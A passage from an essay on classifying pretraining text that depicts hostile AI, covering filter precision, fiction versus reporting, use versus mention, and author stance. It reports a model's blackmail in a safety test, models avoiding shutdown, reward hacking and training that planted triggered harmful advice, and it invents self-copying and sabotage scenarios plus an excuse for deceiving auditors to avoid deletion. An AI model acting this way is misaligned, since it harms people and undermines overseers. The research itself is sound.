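| 0.1% | 1% | 9.2% |
| 1% | 11% | 8.4% |
| 3% | 32% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 54% | 4.5% |

The paper gives no base rate, so any row could be correct. If 1% of the text is truly positive, about 41.5 billion of the 46.5 billion tokens that the filter removed from the pretraining corpus did not belong to the category. Lower recall would reduce precision in every row.

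These figures also depend on what counts as a correct flag, so the same 9.3% can describe a fairly good filter or a very poor one. The filter would have much higher precision as a detector of any discussion of AI, since a page about neural networks would count as a success. It would do worse under the narrower definition, text in which a machine chooses to act against people, than under the researchers' own positive class, because fewer documents would qualify.

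The researchers could also have used the labelled set to calculate a false-positive rate, the share of its 299 documents outside the positive class that the filter flagged. That rate would not apply to the web, however, because they had picked many of the documents for their science-fiction terms or their closeness to AI safety.

A better way to check precision would be to read 200 flagged documents chosen at random. If 22 were positive, precision would be about 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 7% to 16%. That range is narrow enough to show whether most of the removed text was removed by mistake. The reading would take a few days and cost very little compared with training even one of the models.

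### What the researchers concluded

Tice and colleagues chose recall over precision so that they could be confident the filter removed most AI content. They say the rule is likely unsuitable for production training runs, and suggest multi-stage filters or trained classifiers to reduce false positives.

For the experiment, this was a reasonable choice. Every document the filter missed would have made the filtered corpus more like the unfiltered one, while wrongly removing a page about electrical equipment did almost no harm. The errors that removed neutral and friendly writing about AI are harder to excuse. In a personality test, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on negative traits such as psychopathy. The researchers think it had learned too little about how an AI system should behave, which pushed its answers toward random guessing.

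Filtering also added little once the training data included the synthetic documents about aligned AI. The table shows how often models trained with those documents chose the misaligned action on the article questions.

| Stage | Unfiltered corpus | Filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| After post-training, no system prompt | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| After post-training, prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless | 9.3% | 7.3% |

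Filtering improved alignment by a small absolute amount before post-training, but afterwards it helped or hurt depending on the prompt. The researchers judged that such gains did not justify the complexity of filtering at scale or the risk of losing useful text. Kyle O'Brien, one of the team, wrote in 2026 that adding synthetic documents about aligned AI had improved alignment far more than filtering, so they did not make filtering a central recommendation.

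Another reason is that a filtered model would know less about AI. When Tice and colleagues announced the work on LessWrong in December 2025, the commenter Jozdien guessed that filtering would make models better behaved at first and cause trouble later. Jozdien gave the example of reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. A model that has never read about reward hacking may try it less often. But if training rewards it for doing so anyway, it has no context for what it has done, and Jozdien expected it to become misaligned more easily and to correct itself less. One of the researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering out AI discourse, and predicted that filtered models would reason much worse about AI. That could hurt the models' work on alignment, as Raemon had also argued, and their advice to policymakers and the public on the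 risks.

The terms "MIRI", "Redwood Research" and "RLHF" flag alignment research whenever they appear. A developer who wants a model to understand that research would first have to delete them from the list, although they may be among the list's most reliable signs that a document discusses misaligned AI.

Tice and colleagues still see a use for narrower filters, such as one that removes detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning. That writing could help a model infer when it is being monitored. A technical manual on the subject may contain no hostile AI and no criticism, so a developer who wanted to remove it would need a separate label.

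## Fiction and reporting

A blocklist like the one Tice and colleagues built can flag a novel about a murderous computer and a lab's report on a deceptive model for the same words, but a developer may want to treat them differently. Removing one robot novel from a corpus leaves thousands more, while the lab report may be the only account of what a particular system did. A researcher who counts hostile portrayals may also want to know whether a rise comes from newspapers changing their tone or from novelists publishing more. Removing stories also matters less if models learn less about how to behave from them than from reports.

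To act on any of this, someone has to decide which documents are fiction.

### What makes a text fiction

Falsehood is a poor test of whether a text is fiction. A made-up news item about a chatbot that poisoned a family is a hoax, not fiction, while a historical novel is still fiction even if it gets every battle right.

Some philosophers define fiction by how readers are meant to respond to it. Kendall Walton, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), likens stories to the props in children's games. If the players agree that tree stumps are bears, anyone who finds a stump has to imagine a bear there. Similarly, a reader of *2001* has to imagine a ship's computer that kills. Gregory Currie, in *The Nature of Fiction* (1990), puts more weight on the author. On his account, a text is fiction if its author intends readers to make-believe what it says, and to do so because they recognise that intention.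 For labelling purposes, then, a text is fiction if its author invites readers to imagine what it describes rather than believe it.

Walton and Currie would handle some web pages differently. On Reddit's NoSleep forum, members post horror stories as true experiences, and the rules require commenters to play along. On Walton's account, these posts are fiction because of how the forum uses them. On Currie's, an annotator has to guess what an anonymous poster intended. Walton's account is easier to apply if the annotator knows which site the text came from.

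The wording of a text often doesn't reveal whether it is fiction. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1975 that no property of a text's language is enough to identify it as fiction, since a novelist can write any sentence that a reporter can. Contributors to the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction site, write horror as clinical case files. One file describes a 1970s home computer whose program insults its keepers and wants to escape. Journalists also use techniques from fiction, such as opening features with a scene and dialogue.

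One of the better cues that a text is fiction is narration that states a character's thought without attributing it to the character. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) quotes a romance novel in which the heroine orders pizza and the narration continues, "To hell with counting calories today." The literary theorist Ann Banfield treated grammatical features of this kind as signposts of fiction, and reporters rarely write this way. But the cue is missing from the SCP file and from any summary of the novel.

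Web pages usually have other clues to whether a text is fiction, such as the site's name, a "science fiction" tag or a link to the next chapter. Developers tend to remove these along with the menus and adverts, so a training window may contain only part of a chapter. Showing annotators the original page would make their labels more accurate, but it would also give them information that the model never gets, which is a drawback when predicting what the model will learn.

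### Texts that mix invention and report

Much of what people write about hostile AI describes invented events without being fiction. Someone who writes a plot summary, for example, wants readers to believe that the film contains these events. A label therefore has to distinguish whether the events happened from whether the writer asks readers to imagine them. The table shows the errors that result from giving a document a single label, "fiction" or "non-fiction".

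| Text | What is invented | What the author asserts | What a single label loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot summary | The computer and its murders | The film contains them | "Non-fiction" makes the murders look like real events |
| Review | The story | An opinion of the work | Which sentences describe the plot and which judge it |
| Fan wiki | Characters and the history of their world | The original works support each entry | That an encyclopaedia-style biography concerns a machine that never existed |
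| News that opens with *The Terminator* | The film's events | Everything after the opening | That one borrowed image supplies all the violence |
| Narrative forecast | Companies, scenes, exact dates | Something like this could well happen | "Fiction" hides the forecast, and "non-fiction" turns scenes into events |
| Role-play log | The persona and its plans | Usually nothing | That a real chatbot wrote the threats |
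| News report of a safety test | The company, the staff, their emails | A real model responded as described | Which half of the story happened |

*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an essay from the newsletter Stat Significant, shows how a statement about fictional AI can be mistaken for one about real AI. The essay uses a model trained to read more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries, pick out those with an AI character, and classify the character as friend or foe. AI was the villain about half the time, a share that has stayed constant for seventy years. The essay includes the joke that "there's roughly a 50% chance that AI will seek our annihilation". An annotator who saw only that sentence would take a statistic about films for a forecast. The essay also mentions *Terminator 2*, in which a heroic AI fights an evil one, so a single "friend or foe" label is too coarse for some films.

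News articles about AI often open with fiction. Transformer's article on the dangers of science fiction starts with *I, Robot* and *2001*, then turns to real models that deceive users and avoid shutdown, and describes some of this behaviour as eerily similar to that of the fictional machines. If a developer's software splits the article after the opening, the first part looks like film criticism and the second like a safety report.

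AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is harder to classify. It narrates the coming years month by month through an invented company called OpenBrain, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone. It invites readers to imagine the scenes, but also to take the general course of events seriously as a forecast. By the definition above, it is fiction in its details and assertion in its outline, so an annotator who has to choose one label will be partly wrong.

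In a role-play log, a user sets a scene and a chatbot continues it, and by convention neither asserts anything. If the user then posts the chatbot's lines under the heading "It threatened me", the post is a report, even if it is misleading, because it uses those lines as evidence of a real threat.

Reports of safety tests are just as easy to misread, because only a few words may show that the scenario was fictional. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail "in a theoretical testing scenario". Without that phrase, the sentence would seem to report a real crime. The engineer the model threatened didn't exist, but the model did write the threat, so "fictional" and "real" are both partly right.

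Models can also confuse fiction with reporting. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes an early version of the model that sometimes referred to a chicken company called Jones Foods as if it were background knowledge. Researchers had invented the company for an earlier experiment on deceptive models.

### How well people and models tell genres apart

Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) report the most encouraging figures in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, a study of fiction in 573,000 English conversations with ChatGPT. All three read the same 300 conversations and marked whether the user had asked for fiction. Their average pairwise Cohen's kappa was 0.90 for fiction, 0.82 for fan fiction and 0.80 for sexually explicit material. An OpenAI model identified fiction with 97% precision and 94% recall, measured against the labels the three settled on together.

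These numbers would probably be lower for web pages, because chatbot users usually have to ask for a story and web pages seldom include such a request. The three readers had also designed the categories. About a third of the conversations contained fiction, so the 97% figure is based on roughly a hundred flagged examples from a collection where fiction is common.

Their instructions to the model also defined fiction more broadly than Walton or Currie would, as anything "imaginative, speculative, or not grounded in real-world facts". That suited a search for unexpected kinds of storytelling, and it covers role-play. But it would include an earnest essay on how a future AI might escape its developers, because the essay is speculative. A team that used this definition to classify portrayals of hostile AI would label much of the safety literature as fiction.

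Keyword search did badly even on this easier material. A search for "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene" returned 200,334 conversations, close to the model's 195,271, but the two sets overlapped by only about half. "Script" also matched requests for computer code. *ChatGPT* (2023), a paper on using that chatbot to label web genres, points out that the words in a text may be enough to identify its topic but not its genre.

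People agree less when they have to choose among many genres. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), annotators sorted texts by genre without knowing that correct labels existed. From a single sentence, they matched the original label 68% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.53. With a longer passage, they reached 81% and 0.66, but still confused academic writing, biographies and textbooks. The effect of context matters more for labeling hostile AI than confusion between textbooks and biographies, which would do no harm. An annotator who sees one menacing sentence has much less information than one who sees the page around it.

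Researchers who label web genres have long had to classify pages that mix genres. Under the scheme in *The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification of Documents* (2022), annotators can give a page a primary, a secondary and a tertiary genre, and should rely on concrete features of the text instead of their overall impression. In *CLASSLA-web* (2024), a classifier sorted documents from seven South Slavic web corpora into genres such as news, opinion and "prose/lyrical". Only 3% to 5% of documents had no genre with a probability of at least 0.8, and the researchers found that this threshold was very good at isolating pages with several genres.

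That approach would catch a news article with a short story pasted into it, but it would not help with a plot summary. A plot summary belongs to a single genre and could get a confident "information" label even if it only describes murders by a fictional computer. Genre labels describe the kind of document, but assigning a hostile-AI label also requires knowing whether the AI in the document exists.

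Genre can bias a language model's answer about whether events really happened, so asking one may not fill that gap. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) gave four models genuine articles from a celebrity-news dataset and asked whether each was real or fake. The table shows how often two of the models wrongly answered "fake".

| Model | Entertainment news (1,421 articles) | Hard news (379 articles) |
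|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no meaningful gap. Sorting the articles by genre was comparatively easy. Two people coding 400 of them agreed with a kappa of 0.86, and their joint labels matched DeepSeek's 93% of the time. Style doesn't seem to explain the gap either. When Lai had 50 entertainment articles rewritten as hard news, DeepSeek's error rate stayed at 10% and GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%.

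Lai did not test news about AI, but similar errors could occur there. A true report that a model blackmailed an engineer in a test sounds like a film plot, and a classifier prone to calling true stories fake might label it fiction. Telling DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker for entertainment news corrected about half of its errors, while similar instructions barely helped GPT-5.2. DeepSeek was also inconsistent, changing its answer on 94 of the 249 entertainment articles it had wrongly called fake when Lai reran them with the same prompt and the temperature set to zero.

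### Does a fictional frame change what a model learns?

Whether these errors matter depends on how models learn from stories. On one view, a model picks up patterns of character from any text that contains characters, so a novel about a treacherous computer belongs in the category as much as a report does. On the opposing view, when a text is clearly framed as fiction, a model may recognise it as fiction and learn how such stories go without learning anything about how to act.

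An experiment by Roland and So indirectly supports the first view. They trained two copies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts hidden words, on two billion words each. One copy was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on three parts Wikipedia to one part novels. On unseen Wikipedia articles, the second copy did slightly worse overall, predicting 63% of hidden words correctly against 65%. But it was better at predicting pronouns like "she" and "them", and the words "know", "want" and "could". It had learned from novels how to keep track of people and their reasoning, and it applied this to an encyclopaedia. However, BERT only predicts hidden words, so the experiment can't show whether a model also imitates a character's behaviour.

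*Story Imprinting* (2026) directly tested whether fiction affects a model's conduct by training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of them, the adviser is helpful until insulted by the other person, then starts giving subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the chats with insults. The stories contained no AI, and the training examples presented them openly as fiction, with a user asking for a story and the assistant writing one.

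Narration alone could also have an effect. In another experiment, the characters always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they liked the work in some stories and disliked it in others. The researchers then offered a second model, Kimi-K2.6, a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories in which the characters seemed to like the work, and 16% of the time after stories in which they seemed to dislike it.

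An obvious fictional frame did not prevent the transfer, but it may have weakened it. The main experiments cannot rule this out because they had no matching set of factual reports. The stories were also artificial and concentrated. Transfer was substantially weaker when stories were mixed into text resembling pretraining data, which is closer to how a novel appears in a web corpus.

The second view also has evidence, mostly about belief. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents that asserted false facts. Some documents opened with a warning that they were synthetic and false. The warning weakened belief in the most outlandish claims but had little effect on belief in plausible ones, although the same models easily recognised the documents as false when asked. The researchers also trained a model on chats with an instruction saying that the facts were false and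 that it must pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer repeated the false facts. The same kind of instruction at the top of ordinary documents was less effective at preventing belief.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found disclaimers just as weak. After training on documents with a strongly worded notice of fictionality at the start and end, a small model identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. With no notice, the average over the same four test sets was about 15%, so the notices did not appear to help. Penman then built a module that adjusts the training updates themselves, and the figure rose to about 91%. A model can evidently store a claim as fiction, but a label in the text may not be enough to make it do so.

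A realistic article with a disclaimer is a poor substitute for a novel, which shows that it is fiction on almost every page. Playing a character may be a closer comparison. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that training a model to play a character changed surprisingly little of what the model internally treated as true. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly, changed much more of it. Another training method had an effect between the two, and began to instil the character's worldview in the larger model.

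A model can correctly identify HAL 9000 as fictional and still behave like it, so these findings on belief don't settle how a model will behave. The evidence that framing protects against effects on behaviour is weaker. Penman cites earlier work in which a model trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled "forbidden" adopted the misbehaviour nearly as often as one trained on the same examples without the label.

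One result appears to favour the second view, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the fictional frame. Tice and colleagues also tried to improve their models with fiction, including 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The fiction helped much less than the article-like documents about aligned AI. However, the articles covered the same high-stakes dilemmas as the test questions, and nearly every sentence was about how an AI should behave, while the rewritten stories averaged about 170,000 tokens, mostly plot and scenery. The researchers name both differences as possible explanations.

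For now, the case for including fiction in the category is stronger than the case for exempting it, because openly fictional stories have changed a model's behavior and simple disclaimers have mostly failed. Annotators should still record whether a text is fiction, so that developers can give stories less weight if later experiments justify it.

*Story Imprinting* also suggests that the kind of character may matter more than the genre. When helpful and dismissive characters in the training stories had different quirks, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. If that carries over to novels, HAL 9000, which is courteous before it starts killing, could influence an assistant more than the openly hostile Skynet. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs had no significantly greater effect than stories about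 people, which weakens the case for restricting the label to portrayals of AI.

Researchers could test the effect of the frame more cleanly by writing the same hostile acts as a novel chapter, a news report and a plot summary, then training a separate copy of a model on each. *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment* proposes a simpler experiment that needs no training. Researchers would give a model a scenario in which developers plan to replace an AI, written either dramatically or plainly, and ask for either a story or a realistic prediction. If the dramatic version led to more sabotage even in the predictions, that would suggest that story conventions affect the model's predictions about real AI systems.

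## Depiction, endorsement and sarcasm

A newspaper can print "the AI will kill us all" without endorsing the claim. The words may come from a protester, a film character, or a columnist who finds the idea silly. Even when annotators know that a text is non-fiction, they have to work out which claims its author endorses and whether that should affect the label.

### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Skynet kills people" uses a name to talk about a machine, while "'Skynet' has six letters" mentions the name to describe the name itself. The distinction extends to whole claims. A writer can make a claim, or mention somebody else's to report, examine or attack it.

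In these invented passages, the same hostile sentence occurs in five ways.

| How the sentence occurs | Passage | What the author commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | "I worked on this system for three years. The AI will kill anyone who tries to switch it off." | The AI will do this |
| Quoted | "'The AI will kill anyone who tries to switch it off,' the protester told reporters. The company declined to comment." | The protester said this |
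| Attributed to a character | "Okafor put down her tea. 'The AI will kill anyone who tries to switch it off,' she said, and the lights went out." | Nothing about the real world |
| Analysed | "'The AI will kill anyone who tries to switch it off' combines two predictions: that the system will want to keep running, and that it will be able to kill." | The claim has these two parts |
| Rebutted | "My uncle insists the AI will kill anyone who tries to switch it off. It books dental appointments. I switch it off every night at six." | The AI won't do this |

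If the label covers text that shows a machine choosing to act against people, the Okafor story qualifies even though its author asserts nothing. The rebuttal doesn't qualify, because the only AI it shows is one that books dental appointments. The analysis names a hostile act without showing one, so it probably doesn't qualify either, though an annotator could reasonably disagree. This test differs from hate speech moderation, where a moderator would treat an assertion very differently from a rebuttal because repeating an insult to condemn it is usually harmless and often useful.

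Quotations are awkward to label. An article that quotes a protester calling AI murderous portrays a hostile AI about as vividly as one that makes the claim itself. The quoted words can also come from an AI. A safety report that prints a model's threat to an engineer only reports the threat, but it still accurately shows an AI threatening someone. A codebook that exempted all quotations would therefore exclude some of the clearest examples of the category.

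Developers still have good reason to want a classifier that distinguishes use from mention. Without one, a filter meant to remove stories about killer robots would also remove articles explaining why a particular robot is incapable of killing people.

### How often models confuse them

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured this confusion on counterspeech, which are replies that challenge hateful or false statements. These replies are a hard test because they tend to repeat what they attack. In one example, a social media post calls the COVID-19 vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply repeats the phrase to say it is inaccurate. Across 1,826 pairs of statements and replies, the longest sequence of words shared by both averaged 3.4 words.

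The hateful statements and their expert-written replies came from two existing collections. The misinformation came from social media, with replies written partly by ordinary users and partly by recruited participants. Two annotators checked a sample of 160 texts, in which every original statement used the problematic language and every reply only mentioned it.

The researchers set two tasks. In one, they told a model that a text contained possibly hateful or false language and asked whether the author was using or mentioning it. In the other, they asked only whether the text was hateful, or whether it was misinformation. The table shows how often three OpenAI models were wrong.

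| Task | Texts | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use or mention of hate? | Replies | 18% | 7% | 20% |
| | Original statements | 15% | 20% | 4% |
| Use or mention of misinformation? | Replies | 34% | 8% | 23% |
| | Original statements | 40% | 50% | 4% |
| Hateful? | Replies | 26% | 11% | 9% |
| | Original statements | 13% | 22% | 20% |
| Misinformation? | Replies | 26% | 22% | 10% |
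| | Original statements | 19% | 14% | 8% |

GPT-4 had the lowest average error on every task, but it was strongly biased toward the label "use" and misclassified 20% of the replies to hate speech as hate speech. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the opposite bias and misclassified half of the false claims as mentions. The hate-speech figures are imprecise (GPT-4's has a margin of nearly 9 percentage points either way), so small differences on that task are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

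A moderation system built on these models would remove some of the speech that opposes hate and falsehood. Even GPT-4 flagged about a tenth of the replies. Older specialised classifiers were worse. Perspective, Google's widely used scoring tool, flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech as toxic and missed 37% of the hateful statements. A classifier trained to spot fake news flagged 98% of the corrections.

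Gligorić and colleagues argue that confusing use with mention causes these wrong flags. On the second task, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had misjudged on the first, compared with 5% of those it had judged correctly. The link is strong for misinformation, but for hate speech alone the figures were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. A badly written reply might also be hard to classify on both tasks without either mistake causing the other.

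The wrong flags depended heavily on subject matter. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jewish people and under 1% of those that defended migrants. Corrections containing "vaccine", "mRNA" or "gene" were more likely to be mistaken for misinformation, and those containing "fake", "lying" or "misleading" were less likely. "Please" was also typical of the wrongly flagged corrections, which suggests that polite corrections were wrongly flagged more often than angry ones. If the same pattern holds for text about AI, a filter would be more likely to wrongly flag a calm technical paper on why a takeover scenario is unlikely than a furious blog post making the same point.

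GPT-4 flagged 25% of the corrective replies that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that didn't, perhaps because people quote word for word when the original language is especially strong.

Better prompts helped a great deal. The researchers tried three with GPT-4: one with a few labelled examples, one with an instruction that mentioning hateful or false language to debunk it doesn't count, and one with both of these plus a request to reason step by step about use and mention before answering.

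| Prompt for GPT-4 | Replies to hate flagged | Hateful statements caught | Corrections flagged | False claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| With examples | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| With instruction | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| With both, and reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

On GPT-4, the combined prompt removed 83% of the wrong flags on replies to hate speech and 59% of those on corrections, and the model caught only slightly fewer harmful statements. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the prompt reduced wrong flags by similar amounts, but the model caught 27% fewer false claims. A developer should therefore measure how many more documents the classifier misses under a new instruction, as well as how many wrong flags the instruction removes.

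Counterspeech is also a relatively easy kind of mention to recognize, because the author openly disagrees with the quoted words. When the newspaper quotes the protester, it expresses no disagreement, so a reader has to infer from the reporting verb that the journalist isn't vouching for the claim.

### Tests for quoted and countering speech

Researchers usually expose this weakness with a functional test, a set of short texts that each check one ability. *HateCheck* (2020) introduced one for hate speech, with 3,728 cases covering 29 abilities. In 173 cases the writer quotes hate speech to denounce it, and in another 141 the writer refers to it without quoting, for example by demanding that someone stop calling a group disgusting. Two classifiers built on Google's BERT model, along with Perspective, got only 16% to 33% of these right, while random guessing would get 50%. A fourth system, SiftNinja,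 got about 80% right, but mainly because it flagged very little, including just 9% of the hateful cases.

*Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (2022) describes an early remedy. A program cuts out the quoted words, and a model judges whether they are hateful and then whether the rest of the text supports them. The program flags the text only if both answers are yes. This procedure would suit the protester's quotation, but it requires explicit quotation marks and would not help with the remark about the uncle and the dental appointments.

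Larger models were not always more accurate. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three open models on *HateCheck*'s quoted counterspeech. Averaged over several definitions of hate speech, Llama-3 misclassified 94% of cases, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%.

The most recent results are much better, though uneven. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current Chinese models on *HateCheck* in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful cases) above 95%. But one, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 quotations, or 16%. Wang and Song don't report this figure for the other three. *HateCheck* has been public for years, so models may have seen its sentences in training.

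MiniMax's explanations show that it recognised the text was quoting someone but called it hateful anyway because it repeated a derogatory phrase. It applied a rule under which even quoting such a phrase counts as hateful. That rule is wrong under the benchmark's definition of hate speech, but it could be what a developer wants in a training-data filter, so the instructions have to specify whether quotations count.

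English results may not hold in other languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the tests to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and reports that current models still struggled with counterspeech in those languages.

Accuracy on separate sentences can also hide inconsistency. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built 163 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. The sentences in each pair share a subject, but only one is misogynistic. In 72 of the pairs, they also share a slur, which one sentence reports and the other condemns. On those 72 pairs, the best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly, but labelled both sentences correctly in only 82% of the pairs. A classifier that relied only on the slur would label half of the sentences correctly, but never both in a pair.

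A leading language model got every pair right, but it had helped to create the test and had seen its design, so its score is an upper bound and not a fair estimate. It also marked two of the templates for "used" slurs as borderline, because they report a slur without condemning it. The paper's running example, "She was called [a slur]", has the same problem. It counts as misogynistic, though it could equally come from a witness statement. Neither "used" nor "condemned" is correct when the author only reports the slur.

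The same design would work for hostile AI. Each pair would put the same sentence, such as "the AI will kill anyone who tries to switch it off", in a story and in a rebuttal, so a keyword filter would fail on every pair.

A developer who wants to know both what a text depicts and what its author's stance is needs a model that can judge the two separately. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested a similar ability by asking four models to judge the same text by different criteria. One criterion was whether the text contained prominent offensive language. Another concerned the author's intention and excluded quotation, criticism and neutral reporting.

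The revealing texts are those for which the two questions have different right answers, such as a neutral report full of foul language. The table shows how often the two strongest models answered both questions correctly on such texts.

| Dataset | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| X-Sensitive (social media posts) | 78% | 75% |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 74% | 72% |
| ToxicChat (messages to chatbots) | 55% | 56% |
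| OpenAI Moderation Dataset | 41% | 54% |

A model that always gave the same answer to both questions would score zero, so these models separate the criteria to some extent. But they often flagged joking or quoted language that was too mild or incidental to count, and on some datasets they missed most of the hostile intent. Zhang and colleagues derived the labels behind these figures from scores given by another model, GPT-4.1. Five people with a background in language technology labelled 200 of the texts, and any two of them agreed on the author's intention 71% of the time on average. The sample deliberately included many difficult texts, but people would probably also disagree about some of the models' apparent errors.

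The obvious next step is to write a fuller definition into the prompt and check carefully whether it works, since recent results suggest it may not. Two of the models that Wang and Song tested often missed hateful statements about women but caught the same statements about another group. Adding a definition that named sex as a protected category made no significant difference. One model also stopped flagging some attacks on immigrants because the definition left out immigration status.

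Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found similar trouble with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. The older models they tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, had low agreement with labels from those communities (kappa between −0.10 and 0.30). Definitions improved some models' results and worsened others'. Models given definitions also used many words from them in their explanations, whichever label they chose, so an explanation that repeats the codebook's wording is poor evidence that the model applied it.

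Adding a sentence that reclaimed language is not a violation lowered the violation scores from ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed slurs, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its results improved because it had been flagging too much, and Chance and Chang conclude that it became more lenient without getting better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory use. Adding "warnings about AI don't count" to a hostile-AI prompt could have the same effect, and a developer would notice only by checking documents that should still be flagged.

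### What endorsement could mean

A codebook for extremist propaganda can reasonably ask whether the author endorses the violence described, but this question works badly for hostile AI because few authors want AI to harm people. "Endorse" is also ambiguous, since it can mean believing a claim or approving of an act. A researcher who expects an AI takeover believes it will happen but dreads it, while a film fan who cheers for HAL 9000 approves, in a way, of an AI harming people without believing that it will happen. One annotator could therefore say that the researcher endorses hostile AI, and another could say that the fan does.

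Four attitudes come up often enough to need their own rules:

- **Predicting:** "Within ten years an AI will lock its operators out and keep the power stations for itself."
- **Excusing:** "Of course the model lied to the auditors. They were going to delete it. What would you have done?"
- **Wishing:** "Let the machines have the planet. We've had our turn, and look at it."
- **Warning:** "Don't give it the power stations. It will lock its operators out and keep them for itself."

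Excusing is closest to what a worried developer would mean by endorsement. It presents the deception as sensible and supplies a reason that a model in a similar position could apply to itself. Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs dwelt on the characters' reasons and improved its models' behaviour, so text that gives persuasive reasons for bad behaviour could plausibly make a model's behaviour worse.

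Sincere wishes for machine rule are rarer and don't always involve hostility. A small number of writers welcome AI as humanity's successor, but most of them imagine a peaceful handover. An essay like this may alarm readers without depicting a machine that acts against people. Other wishes for machine rule are complaints about human beings, and the writer would not want them to come true.

Predictions and warnings are hard to separate, since most people who predict a disaster would like to prevent it. The more practical difficulty is that both can contain the same sentences as a story. Here is an invented piece of fiction:

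"On the ninth night the system copied itself to a server in Oslo. It waited until the technicians had gone home. Then it cut the power to the ward."

And here is a warning:

"This is what careless deployment could look like. On the ninth night the system copied itself to a server in Oslo. It waited until the technicians had gone home, then cut the power to the ward. Nobody has to let this happen."

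The story takes up two thirds of the warning. Other warnings are likely to have a similar structure, because a warning has to make the danger believable, and the usual way to do that is to describe it in detail rather than say only that "AI could have negative consequences." The more persuasive a warning is, the more closely its middle tends to resemble fiction, and the author's disapproval may take up only a sentence at each end. In a long document, those sentences may not fall in the same training window as the scenario.

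How much the author's attitude matters depends on what a model learns from the text. If it learns from the events described and ignores the attitude, a warning about hostile AI is as risky to train on as a story about it. Filtering with a label that exempts warnings would then leave much of the suspect text in the corpus, including detailed scenarios by the people most worried about AI, but including warnings in the label would remove a good deal of the safety literature. TurnTrout's post on self-fulfilling misalignment would be a borderline case, since it discusses predictions of bad behaviour to help prevent that behaviour.

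If an author's attitude affects what a model learns, exempting warnings from the label makes sense. The evidence so far is mixed. Disclaimers mostly failed, but Tice and colleagues' models improved after training on documents that often mentioned a harmful option. In those documents, though, the AI itself rejects the option. In a warning, the AI takes it and the human author disapproves, so the text still gives the model a bad example of an AI, even though the author sets a good one.

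Given this uncertainty, a developer filtering for depictions would do better to include warnings in the category and record the author's attitude separately. The developer can still use the attitude to decide what happens to a document, for instance by keeping a safety paper that describes as many murders as a novel the filter would remove. A researcher who studies public opinion needs to know the attitude anyway, because a forecast of doom and a joke about doom are different evidence of what people believe.

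### Sarcasm

In 2011 Ken Jennings, a champion of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was losing to IBM's Watson computer when he added to his final answer that he welcomed "our new computer overlords". The line adapts a joke from *The Simpsons*, and people have since repeated versions of it about many advances in AI. Jennings was conceding with good humor, although his words literally express submission to machine rule.

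Sarcasm and related kinds of humour matter to a hostile-AI label in different ways, as three invented texts show.

| Kind | Text | What the author probably means | Depicts hostile AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlord joke | "The vacuum cleaner found its own way back to the charger. I, for one, welcome our robot overlords." | Mild admiration for a vacuum cleaner | No |
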